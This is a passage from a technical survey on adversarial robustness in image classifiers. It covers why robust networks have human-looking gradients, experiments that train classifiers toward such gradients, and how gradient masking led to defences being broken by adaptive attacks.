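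Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis is that logit gradients look meaningful when the implicit density is close to the true density of images. They tested it by pushing the two together and apart. Score matching trains a network's score to match the real one. Nobody knows the real score of photographs, but the squared difference between the two scores equals, up to a constant, an expression that needs only samples:

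$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2 f_i(x)\big) + \tfrac12\|\nabla_x f_i(x)\|^2\Big]$$

The first term, the sum of the second derivatives over all pixels, is strongly negative where the logit has a sharp peak. Minimising the whole expression therefore puts real images near peaks of the density, where the slope is small. Srinivas and Fleuret estimated the first term by adding a little noise to an image and measuring how far the logit dropped. Without a further penalty, training failed because the network could lower the objective without limit by placing an ever thinner spike on each training image.

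They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one with score matching, another with the reverse, which they call anti-score-matching, and a third with only a penalty on the size of its logit gradients. They generated pictures from each network by following a logit gradient from random inputs, and checked how often an independent classifier recognised the intended class.

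| Training | Accuracy on test images | Generated pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient-size penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

None of the pictures looked realistic, but those from the last two networks were smoother. Those two networks also had the most human-looking gradients, and the anti-score-matched network had the noisiest.

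This is better evidence than a correlation among existing networks, because the researchers deliberately changed the density in both directions. But when they tried other settings of the score-matching penalty, the share of recognised pictures ranged from 41% to 86% among networks with more than 70% accuracy, with no clear order. The ordinary network's density was also plainly wrong, since it was higher for noisy images than for real ones. And the simple penalty on gradient size beat score matching in the main comparison, although it isn't designed to model images. Srinivas and Fleuret called this surprising and left it as an open question.

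Srinivas and Fleuret also replaced the pixels that a gradient ranked least relevant with the image's average colour, and measured how much accuracy the ordinary network lost. It lost less when the pixels were chosen using gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks than when they were chosen using its own gradient. A gradient from a different network can identify dispensable pixels if it describes the photographs well, even if it contains little information about the network under study. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers.

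### Changes that keep an image natural

A plain penalty on gradient size treats all directions in pixel space alike, so it is not obvious why it should favour directions that mean something to people. Srinivas and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023, based on the idea that natural images lie on a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. In CIFAR-10, for instance, each image consists of 3,072 numbers, but 216 directions account for 95% of the variation among images.

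At any photograph, some small changes stay on the manifold, such as a slight turn of the head or a change in the light. These are the tangent directions. Most other changes add something like static and lead off the manifold. Every gradient splits into a part along the tangent directions and a part at right angles to them. If *P* is the operation that keeps only the tangent part, a network has on-manifold gradient alignment to degree ρ when

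$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x) - P\,\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2} \le \rho$$

The left-hand side is the off-manifold share of the squared gradient. A second definition concerns the network's behaviour. Let *u* be random noise with the same spread in every pixel, and let *u*_off be the part of that noise that leads off the manifold. The network has relative off-manifold robustness to degree ρ when

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u)-f(x)]^2} \le \rho$$

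Srinivas and colleagues proved that these two fractions become equal as the noise shrinks to zero. For small noise, the change in output is the gradient times the noise, summed over pixels. If the noise has variance σ² in each pixel, the average squared change is σ² times the squared length of the gradient. For off-manifold noise, it is σ² times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. The σ² cancels in the ratio, leaving the first fraction.

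For example, let *f* = 3*a* + *b* + *k*, where *a* is the coordinate along the manifold, *b* is the coordinate off it and *k* is a constant. The gradient is (3, 1). Its squared length is 10, of which the off-manifold direction contributes 1, or 1/10. If we add independent noise with variance 0.01 to each coordinate, the noise in the output has variance 0.1. The off-manifold noise contributes 0.01 of that, which is again 1/10.

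This theorem applies to any smooth function, whether or not it was trained to be robust. It does not explain why training would make the off-manifold share of the gradient small, or why such a gradient would look right to a person.

### Where the static comes from

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) gives a possible reason why ordinary gradients look like noise. It studies a simple two-layer network whose training inputs lie on a flat manifold, so they don't vary in ℓ of the *d* possible directions. Each training step changes a neuron's weights by a combination of the training inputs. The weights in those ℓ directions therefore keep their random initial values throughout training.

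Those leftover values appear in the input gradient. If *k* of the *m* neurons are active for a given image, the off-manifold part of the gradient has, with high probability, a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

If half the neurons are active and 2,856 of 3,072 directions are missing, roughly as in CIFAR-10, the length is at least 0.48 however long training lasts. Under stronger conditions on the network's size, they also proved that a fairly small step in those directions can flip the label.

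Some of the static in a gradient may be left over from the random weights that training started from. Melamed and colleagues show that smaller starting weights, or a sufficiently strong penalty on the size of the weights, reduce this static. Their proof covers networks in which only the first layer is trained. Real photographs also vary at least a little in nearly every direction, so training does change a real network's weights in those directions.

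Robust training would remove much of this noise if Srinivas and colleagues are right about how it works. A penalty on the squared gradient splits into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. The network needs some slope along the manifold to tell cats from dogs, so flattening that slope raises the training loss, while flattening the off-manifold slope doesn't. A penalty that treats every direction equally should therefore remove the off-manifold part first.

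In linear models with a penalty on the weights, the weights provably end up as a combination of the training images, with no off-manifold part left. For deep networks, the corresponding claim remains a hypothesis, and Srinivas and colleagues list the lack of a rigorous argument among their paper's limitations. Later papers sometimes cite it less cautiously. Zaher and colleagues, for instance, use it as the theoretical reason why robust networks have gradients that follow the manifold. The theorem shows only that if a network is much less sensitive off the manifold than on it, its gradient must lie close to the manifold. Whether adversarial training produces such networks has to be measured.

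In some cases, though, flattening the off-manifold slope reduces accuracy. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) uses "off-manifold" for directions in which images vary only slightly, rather than not at all. If two classes overlap in the directions of large variation, only the small variations distinguish them, so the best classifier has to depend on those. A network that ignored them would be more stable but less accurate.

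### What the best possible classifier responds to

Srinivas and colleagues compare real networks with a Bayes-optimal classifier, one that knows exactly how probable each image is within each class. With equally common classes, the gradient of its log-probability for class *i* is

$$\nabla \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(x \mid j)$$

Every term on the right is a score multiplied by a number. Scores point towards more probable images and so run along the manifold, and a sum of such directions runs along it too. (Strictly, the probabilities are undefined away from the manifold, so the theory uses a slightly noisy version of the data.)

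The gradient should be even more selective. In a photograph of a bird, the bird is the *signal*, the part that carries information about the label. If every class has the same range of backgrounds, the background is a *distractor*. It then adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels out of the formula, just as *g* cancels out of the loss gradient. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier lie on the "signal manifold" and so mark only the bird.

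Their proof needs slightly more than their definition of a distractor provides. If the label depends on whether two pixels match, both bright or both dark, neither pixel alone carries information about the label. The definition therefore lets one of them count as a distractor, even though the best classifier needs both. The proof works if the background also adds no information once the signal is known, which is a reasonable assumption for many photographs. Srinivas and colleagues note that some datasets have no distractor. In a collection that mixed nature photographs with pictures of deep space, the background would be a clue to the label, and a perfect classifier's gradient could cover the whole image.

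One test of the hypothesis that robust networks ignore distractors used handwritten digits with the letter A pasted above or below each one. Noise on the letter affected an ordinary network less than noise on the digit did, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network. This fits the hypothesis, but the letter never varied, so it was about as easy to ignore as a distractor can be.

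### Three regimes of robustness

In their main experiments, Srinivas and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a gradient penalty, random noise or adversarial attacks. They used each method at many strengths and with ten random starts. They estimated the 128 tangent directions at each photograph with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They then moved each image a fixed distance either along those directions or away from them, and measured how much the network's output changed.

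The score to which they compared each gradient came from a diffusion model. Such a model contains a denoiser *D* that predicts the clean version of a noisy image, and the score is

$$\nabla_x \log p(x, \sigma) = \frac{D(x, \sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

where σ is the noise level. They measured the similarity between gradient and score with LPIPS, which passes two pictures through an older image network and compares its internal responses. LPIPS agrees fairly well with people's judgements of similarity, but nobody looked at the gradients to produce these numbers.

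As the strength of robust training grew, the networks passed through three regimes:

- *Weak robustness.* At first the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. More robust training reduced the off-manifold sensitivity, while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. The networks were accurate, but their gradients still looked noisy.
- *Bayes-aligned robustness.* Off-manifold sensitivity fell below on-manifold sensitivity and accuracy remained high. The similarity between gradient and score peaked here.
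- *Excessive robustness.* On-manifold sensitivity began to fall as well. Accuracy dropped steeply along with it, and the gradients became less similar to the score.

All three training methods produced this sequence. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, very strong adversarial training also reduced both accuracy and similarity. Too much robustness may explain the last regime, because a network that barely reacts to natural changes cannot tell natural classes apart.

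These measurements support the theory only indirectly. A random step along the manifold spreads over 128 directions, while a random step of the same length off the manifold spreads over 2,944. For small steps, a network is equally sensitive to both when about 96% of its squared gradient lies off the manifold. A network can therefore count as more robust to off-manifold steps in this experiment even when most of its squared gradient lies off the manifold.

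The comparison with the score also used logit gradients, summed over all classes in the main CIFAR-10 version. A version with one class at a time gave the same pattern. The result about Bayes-optimal classifiers concerns log-probabilities instead. Adding the same function of the input to every logit would change the summed gradient without changing any prediction, so the similarity must depend on how these networks were trained and not only on what they predict.

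Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, directly measured how much of the gradient lies along the data manifold. They generated digits from a model with 10 underlying dimensions, so they knew the tangent directions exactly. The length of the gradient's tangent part was 0.31 of the whole gradient's length in an ordinary network and 0.68 in an adversarially trained one, compared with about 0.1 for a random direction in the 1,024-pixel space. Adversarial training therefore reduced the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length from roughly 90% to 54%, compared with 99% for a random direction.

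Ordinary training may undo some of the alignment. In the same experiments, gradients moved quickly towards the manifold early in training, then drifted away as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also proved that perfect accuracy does not guarantee alignment. They constructed a task on which a classifier makes no errors, yet its gradient lies along the manifold for about half the inputs and at right angles to it for the rest.

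### From the manifold to the human eye

To connect the theory to human perception, Srinivas and colleagues hypothesize that gradients look right to people if and only if they lie on the signal manifold. Geometry alone cannot prove this, because neither the manifold nor the definition of signal includes anything about human vision.

Some evidence comes from a user study by Bordt and colleagues, who asked participants to compare pairs of pictures without telling them anything about gradients or manifolds. In one task, each pair showed the tangent part of a digit network's saliency map and the part at right angles to it. People chose the tangent part as more structured 580 times out of 600 and never chose the other. When the pairs were complete maps with similar average tangent fractions (0.38 and 0.32), people preferred the better-aligned map 315 times and the other 143 times.

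In a third task, people chose which of two maps better highlighted the object in a CIFAR-10 photograph. In 217 cases they chose the gradient multiplied by the photograph, and in 36 they chose the plain gradient. This is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because multiplying by the photograph makes the photograph part of the map.

The study supports the claim that leaving the manifold makes a map look worse. But Bordt and colleagues point out that a *random* direction along the manifold of images as a whole also looks structured, although it has nothing to do with the network or the label. They therefore treat alignment with the manifold as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

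A gradient could lie entirely on the signal manifold and still look partly like static, so restricting the claim to that manifold does not settle the matter. Signal is defined statistically as anything that helps to predict the label, including the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. A perfect classifier for unaltered photographs would use those patterns too, and they could show up in its gradient. The noisy version of the data may avoid this, because enough noise hides faint patterns. But what counts as signal then depends partly on the noise level, and Srinivas and colleagues chose the level at which the estimated score looked best.

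The theory also covers only small changes to real photographs, so it places no limit on how a network labels images far from them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines those distant images by starting from random static and following a network's gradient until the network is 90% confident of a class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class spread over 10 to 20. The 3,060 estimate probably depends somewhat on starting from static. Still, among 18 networks of varying robustness, even the most robust confidently assigned a class to a far larger range of images than people would, and only the classes with the fewest dimensions showed signs of matching human perception.

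### The same look at different distances

Even a gradient that matches the theory's prediction exactly doesn't determine how robust the network is. Suppose the label in the earlier example, *f* = 3*a* + *b* + *k*, depends on whether *f* is positive. The gradient is (3, 1), with length 3.16, for any value of *k*. As with the four-pixel classifier, the distance to the decision boundary is the output margin (how far *f* is from zero) divided by that length. Changing *k* can therefore change an input's distance to the boundary without changing the gradient.

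If *k* makes the output 3.16 at some image, the boundary is at a distance of 1. If *k* makes it 0.316, the boundary is at a distance of 0.1, and an attacker can succeed with a change one tenth as large. Both cases have the same gradient, with an off-manifold share of 1/10. Conversely, the function *a* + 3*b* + *k* has an off-manifold share of 9/10, so its gradient is mostly static, but where its output is 31.6, the boundary is at a distance of 10.

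A gradient's appearance depends on the relative sizes of its components in different directions, while robustness depends on the margin relative to the gradient's total size. A picture of a gradient never shows the margin, and it usually doesn't show the total size either, because researchers rescale the values to make them visible.

In real networks, robust training tends to change the gradient's direction and size together. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, added up the absolute values of the loss gradient over all inputs for ImageNet networks. The average was 3,013 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 57 for an adversarially trained one. For Swin-B, a more recent design, the averages were 3,892 and 37. They write that one can easily tell vulnerable from robust networks just by looking at the gradients. That was true of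 the networks they compared, but the linear example shows why it need not be true of others.

A Swin network trained with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient, and without adversarial examples, kept 51.6% accuracy under a standard set of attacks at 4/255. Adversarial training gave 56.1% and ordinary training gave zero. The penalized network's gradients looked much like those of the adversarially trained network. Reducing the size of the gradient was enough to produce human-looking gradients and most of the robustness, as one would expect if the penalty removes off-manifold sensitivity first.

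A small loss gradient does not prove that a network is robust either. A ten-step attack on the ordinary ResNet-50 failed for 0.25% of the images. The average gradient size on those images was 0.03, compared with 11.8 on the images that the robust ResNet-50 classified correctly under the same attack. Yet the stronger set of attacks reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero. The explanation is probably the one Srinivas and Fleuret gave. When a network is very confident, its loss is almost flat, so a simple attack has little gradient to follow even if the decision boundary is close.

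## Training a classifier to have human-looking gradients

Robust training changes how gradients look as a side effect. Ganz and colleagues tested the reverse by training networks to have human-looking gradients, without showing them any attacked images, and then measuring their robustness. They reasoned that people know which visible features would have to change for an image to deserve another label, and that people ignore other changes. A classifier whose gradients point to the same features might ignore those other changes too.

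Their loss adds one term to the usual cross-entropy:

$$L(x,y) = L_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{C}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_i(x),\, g_i(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the logit of class *i*, *C* is the number of classes and *g*ᵢ(*x*) is a target gradient, a picture of the change that should make *x* look more like class *i*. The cosine depends only on direction. A class adds 0 to the penalty if its gradient points in the same direction as the target, 1 if the two are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

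### Where the target gradients come from

Nobody has a set of correct human-looking gradients to train on. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, an earlier workshop version, Ganz, Kawar and Elad reject the idea of copying them from an adversarially trained network because that would be circular. Near a given image, a network's output is roughly its output at that image plus the gradient times the change in the image. A network that copies a robust teacher's outputs and gradients will therefore behave like the teacher near those images, so its robustness could come from the teacher.

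They therefore used four other sources. Three of them pick a representative image *r*ᵢ for each class and set the target to *r*ᵢ − *x*, so that following it fades the photograph into the representative:

- *One image* uses the same arbitrary training photograph of the class every time.
- *Class mean* uses the average of all training images in the class.
- *Nearest neighbour* uses whichever image in a small sample of the class is closest to *x*, pixel by pixel.

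The fourth source is a diffusion model, which estimates scores for noisy images. The target for class *i* is the score of images in that class minus the score of images in general. This difference is the gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier for the noisy image. The two scores are almost identical at low noise, so their difference means little, and at high noise the difference has little to do with the photograph. The team chose a medium level, where the results look sensible. In slides for a talk on the work, Ganz and colleagues point out a "car" target that adds wheels and a "dog" target that turns a frog into a dog's head.

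### Accuracy under attack

The main tests used AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, on CIFAR-10. The team trained a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network) and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Training | ResNet: clean | ResNet: ℓ2, 0.5 | ResNet: ℓ∞, 8/255 | Transformer: clean | Transformer: ℓ2, 0.5 | Transformer: ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
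| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| One image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% | 78.06% | 15.47% | 0.21% |
| Class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% | 78.98% | 13.73% | 0.17% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% | 79.00% | 13.91% | 0.15% |
| Diffusion scores | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.1% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |
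| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |

For a ResNet trained without attacked images, 55% is a striking result, although its clean accuracy fell by 15 points. The transformer with diffusion targets beat both adversarially trained transformers under ℓ2 attack, but those two were poor classifiers to begin with.

The same pattern appears on STL, a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images. The ℓ∞ budget for STL was 4/255, and the other budgets were the same as for CIFAR-10.

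| Training (ResNet-18) | STL: clean | STL: ℓ2 | STL: ℓ∞ | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: ℓ2 | CIFAR-100: ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 74.36% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Class mean | 70.66% | 58.90% | 33.71% | 58.89% | 19.94% | 2.78% |
| Diffusion scores | 74.79% | 65.96% | 43.53% | 55.94% | 29.25% | 8.24% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 54.90% | 46.33% | 28.30% | 52.92% | 26.31% | 14.63% |
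| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 54.99% | 46.04% | 23.33% | 58.05% | 30.51% | 8.03% |

Adversarial training needs a lot of data, which probably explains its weak results on STL. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, training with diffusion targets gave 25.21% accuracy under ℓ2 attack and 5.50% under ℓ∞ attack, compared with 2.37% and 0% for ordinary training. Diffusion targets also raised accuracy under ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-10 by at least 33 percentage points in four other network designs.

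### Whether the attacks were strong enough

Most attacks follow gradients, so reshaping gradients through this training risks *gradient masking*, in which the local gradient stops pointing towards nearby adversarial examples that still exist. In earlier work, *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier so that a second network could not distinguish its loss gradients, after a small learned adjustment, from real images. On MNIST, the classifier's accuracy was 98.1% under 40-step PGD at a perturbation budget of 0.3, compared with 98.8% on clean digits. The MNIST tests used only two gradient-based attacks, PGD and the one-step gradient sign method, so it is hard to know whether the training removed the adversarial examples or only stopped these attacks from finding them.

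Ganz and colleagues' evidence is better. They tested their networks with AutoAttack, which includes an attack that doesn't use gradients. The workshop version had used 20-step PGD to test the networks trained with cruder targets, and changing to AutoAttack lowered their robust accuracy by only three to five points. The ResNet trained with diffusion targets also did better than the ℓ2 adversarially trained one on five of seven further attacks, which included blurring and salt-and-pepper noise.

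None of these attacks was adaptive, meaning designed around the particular defence. That leaves some doubt, since *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) describes a defence that did well against AutoAttack until an adaptive attack cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 4%. The robust accuracies in the tables are, as always, upper bounds, though nothing in the tables suggests they would fall to zero under a stronger attack.

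### Stronger penalties and combined training

The team also trained networks with diffusion targets at several values of λ. Larger values produced pictures that looked more like the intended class and made the networks more robust. The team interpreted this as a strong correlation between alignment and robustness. But λ scales the whole penalty, so increasing it also strengthens any other effect the penalty has on the network.

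Adding the penalty to adversarial training helped too. The team tried the penalty with standard ℓ2 adversarial training and with TRADES, a variant that also penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Attack in the norm used for training | Attack in the other norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% → 85.54% | 60.82% → 61.73% | 19.63% → 23.52% |
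| TRADES, ℓ∞ | 83.04% → 84.59% | 43.54% → 45.78% | 57.41% → 62.66% |

The paper's headline gains, up to 2.24 points on attacks seen in training and 5.25 on unseen ones, were both with TRADES. Standard adversarial training gained 0.91 and 3.89 points. The team trained each network only once with the penalty and once without, so the 0.91-point gain could be due to chance.

### What else the penalty does

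The penalty requires far more than gradients that look right. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, ten classes and 3,072 inputs per image, so the targets contain about 1.5 billion numbers, compared with the 50,000 labels used in ordinary training.

A simple case shows how much such targets can determine. Suppose each logit is minus half the squared distance between the image and its class representative:

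$$f_i(x) = -\tfrac12\|x-r_i\|^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla f_i(x) = r_i - x$$

With one-image or class-mean targets, this classifier has a penalty of exactly zero. The difference between two of its logits is (*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)·*x* plus a constant, so its slope is the same everywhere. Static hardly affects it, because static rarely lines up with the difference between two representatives. The real networks did not turn into this classifier, since they were much more accurate than a pixel-by-pixel comparison with ten fixed images would be. But the penalty still pulls them towards a very smooth function, which would resist small changes to the image whether or not people found its gradients human-looking.

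The team's own toy experiment shows a similar effect. They placed two classes in alternating clusters along a straight line in a plane and trained a small network with nearest-neighbour targets. Every point and its neighbour lie on the line, so every target points along it, and the penalty discourages slope off the line. An ordinary network classified clean points perfectly but got none right when an attacker could move them by 15 units. The penalised network got 75.5% right under the same attack. Neighbouring clusters are about 45 units apart, so a boundary could lie out of the attacker's reach, but nothing in ordinary training pushes it there.

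The theorem of Srinivas and colleagues makes the same connection for real images. When the target gradients run along the image manifold, the penalty also trains the network to be relatively insensitive to small changes that move an image off the manifold.

Diffusion targets describe noisy images, and training on noisy images can itself make networks robust. The objection to copying a robust teacher therefore applies here too, though less strongly, since no adversarial training took place. Repeating the experiment at several noise levels could show whether robustness depends on the noise level or on how the targets look.

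Gradient size also matters, but the cosine ignores it. Ganz and colleagues stress that they never penalised it, but they don't report whether the gradients shrank anyway. They also write that earlier methods that penalise size do not produce perceptually aligned gradients. However, Ross and Doshi-Velez, in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), and later Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found human-looking gradients in networks trained with such a penalty, which smooths the network. If smoothing alone can make gradients look human, it may explain why a network has both human-looking gradients and robustness.

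### Scrambled targets

To separate the two, one could train with the same penalty but scramble the targets so that they mean nothing to a person. One would also want to keep the size of the gradients equal and try targets that vary smoothly but resemble no object. Ganz and colleagues ran none of these controls.

The closest test is in an earlier paper, *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2019). Their training penalty applied only to the gradient of the correct class. One part pushed that gradient to point in the same direction as a target map, and another kept it small. They made the best target maps by applying SmoothGrad, the averaging method, to an adversarially trained network. As a control, they shuffled the pixels of those maps and changed nothing else. They attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with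 40-step PGD.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary network | 84.39% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Scrambled SmoothGrad maps from the robust network | 85.70% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Size penalty on all class gradients, no maps | 85.41% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Plain gradients from the robust network | 85.39% | 39.93% | 8.2% |
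| SmoothGrad maps from the robust network | 85.69% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| The robust network itself | 90.34% | 59.43% | 25.37% |

Scrambled maps gave about 62% of the intact maps' improvement against attacks of 4/255, but only 13% at 8/255. Much of the resistance to weak attacks therefore didn't require a meaningful picture, while resistance to stronger attacks depended on what the maps contained. Gradient size can't explain why the content mattered. In a similar experiment on MNIST, more scrambling made the gradients smaller but the networks less robust.

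Noack and colleagues conclude that interpretability is a crucial factor. But the useful maps all came from a robust network. SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary network did no better than scrambled maps, even though some of the SmoothGrad maps highlighted a bird's head or the rear of an aeroplane. The robust network's maps may have helped because they carried information about its behaviour, which is the circularity that Ganz and colleagues wanted to avoid. Scrambling also made the targets harder to match, so it changed more than their appearance.

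Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did without the robust teacher, instead training a classifier's loss gradients to concentrate on the edges in each photograph. This improved robustness substantially on full ImageNet. The result supports the idea that the gradients' direction matters, but their size, though not penalised, was not held constant. Their work on size penalties also shows that how a network behaves between training images depends on its design. A ResNet built from ReLUs, units whose response has a sharp kink, gained hardly any robustness from the size penalty, while the same network with smooth units came close to the robustness achieved by adversarial training.

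### Imposed gradients and observed gradients

In Ganz and colleagues' experiment, networks trained with this penalty on these small-image datasets resisted standard attacks better than ordinary networks did, and the choice of targets made a large difference. The experiment also shows that a network can become fairly robust without training on adversarial examples.

Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model, by contrast, sees a few human-looking gradients without knowing what produced them. To infer robustness, they would need to know that other ways of producing such gradients also make models robust, and the experiment tested only one way. Another way is to add the same function to every logit, which can make the logit gradients resemble the photograph without changing any predictions.

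The team's own networks also show that human-looking gradients don't guarantee robustness. The team reports that the transformers trained with the three cruder sources had better-aligned gradients than the ordinary transformer, yet their robust accuracy at 8/255 was about 0.2%. In the workshop version, a ResNet that copied an ℓ∞-robust teacher kept 40.69% accuracy under PGD, and one trained on class means kept 15.65%, although both kinds of training passed the visual test. Networks can also have some robustness without much gradient alignment. On STL, the team saw only minimal alignment in the adversarially trained networks, but one of them still classified 28% of images correctly under the ℓ∞ attack.

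## Defences with human-looking gradients that were broken

At least twice, researchers have offered human-looking patterns as evidence for a new defence, and a better attack has then removed most of the claimed robustness. The original attacks couldn't get useful gradients, so they missed adversarial examples that existed within the allowed perturbation size.

### How an attack can miss

Gradient masking occurs when local gradients fail to point towards nearby adversarial examples. Rounding every pixel to the nearest tenth would cause it in the four-pixel classifier with logits 4*a* + 2*b* and 4*c* + 2*d*. For the image (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4), a tiny change to any pixel would then have no effect on the output, so the input gradient would be zero and the fast gradient sign method would leave the image unchanged. But darkening *a* and *b* by 0.1 and brightening *c* and *d* by 0.1 would still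 change the output from "cat" to "dog".

An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient and keep it for everything else. The gradient's signs are then the same as before, and the attack succeeds. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and using it makes the attack adaptive.

Gradients can also mislead an attacker without vanishing. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini showed this with a defence from a leading security conference. The defence had 92% accuracy on clean images, but its makers' own attack raised accuracy to 100% on a subset of them, even though an attack is meant to cause errors. Carlini changed one character in the code so that the attack moved in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

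Another warning sign is accuracy that stays above zero when researchers remove the limit on how much an attack can change the image. With a budget of 255/255, an attacker can replace the photograph with any other image, so accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of image classifiers for paper ballots, one network still had 16% accuracy under such an attack. The attack had failed to find changes that certainly existed, so its results at smaller budgets would also overstate the network's robustness.

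Standard sets of attacks such as AutoAttack catch many of these problems, but they are not adaptive, meaning designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. The makers of almost all of them had already tried attacks they considered adaptive. The team substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. One of the defences keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at one image is a poor guide to the output for slightly different images. Gradient masking still recurs, and according to *Auto-ART* (2026) no single procedure handles it in every setting.

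### The Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis

Tsipras and colleagues started with robust networks and found that they produced human-looking pictures. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed the reverse inference in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Their Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis is that a model will also be robust if the attacks on it "typically look human-interpretable".

The idea follows from their view that attacks exploit the places where a network's labels differ from the ones people would give. If a network matched people closely enough, an attacker could make it output "dog" only by changing the image until people also saw a dog, which usually takes a large change.

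However, an attack that paints a dog shows only that painting a dog is one way to get the output "dog". A much smaller change might work too. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how large the attacks may be when people judge them, or how much robustness to expect.

### How the defence works

Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defence to support the hypothesis. It makes versions of each photograph that are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarges them to the same size and stacks them, so the network's input has twelve colour channels instead of three. It also adds noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. They took the idea from human vision. Our eyes make small involuntary movements, which give us many slightly different views of an object. The noise, shifting and blurring should make a pattern tuned to individual pixels much less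 effective.

The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a simple classifier to each layer of a trained network, then attacked the network's final output. When they altered a picture of a dog so that the final output was "car", the classifiers on most earlier layers still gave "dog". Attacks on early or middle layers likewise mainly affected the attacked layer and those near it. The researchers therefore combined the layers' predictions into a "self-ensemble". These experiments attacked one layer at a time, so they couldn't show whether a single small change might fool all the layers together.

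They combined the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. An ordinary ensemble averages its members' logits, which lets one very confident member decide the result. If *Z*ₙ,c is the logit that predictor *n* gives to class *c*, CrossMax computes

$$Z'_{n,c} = Z_{n,c} - \max_k Z_{n,k}, \qquad Z''_{n,c} = Z'_{n,c} - \max_m Z'_{m,c}, \qquad Y_c = \operatorname{median}_n Z''_{n,c}$$

and outputs the class with the highest *Y*. The subtractions stop any one predictor or class from dominating. For self-ensembles, whose early layers are less accurate, the rule takes a high-ranking value, such as the third highest, instead of the median.

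Suppose three predictors give the logits (4, 1), (3, 1) and (0, 20) for cat and dog, and an attacker has fooled only the last of them. The averages are 2.3 for cat and 7.3 for dog, so an ordinary ensemble outputs "dog". CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest logit, which gives (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts the highest value for each class, which is already zero, so nothing changes. The medians are 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so CrossMax still outputs "cat".

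### The claimed robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence at 8/255 with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models. The networks in the table had no adversarial training. The headline figures are the accuracy when the altered images pass through the defence again. The "survived" figures are the share of images the defence still classified correctly after the last attack. With a random defence, the headline figure can be higher than the "survived" figure, because an image the defence misclassifies once may be classified correctly with the next draw of noise.

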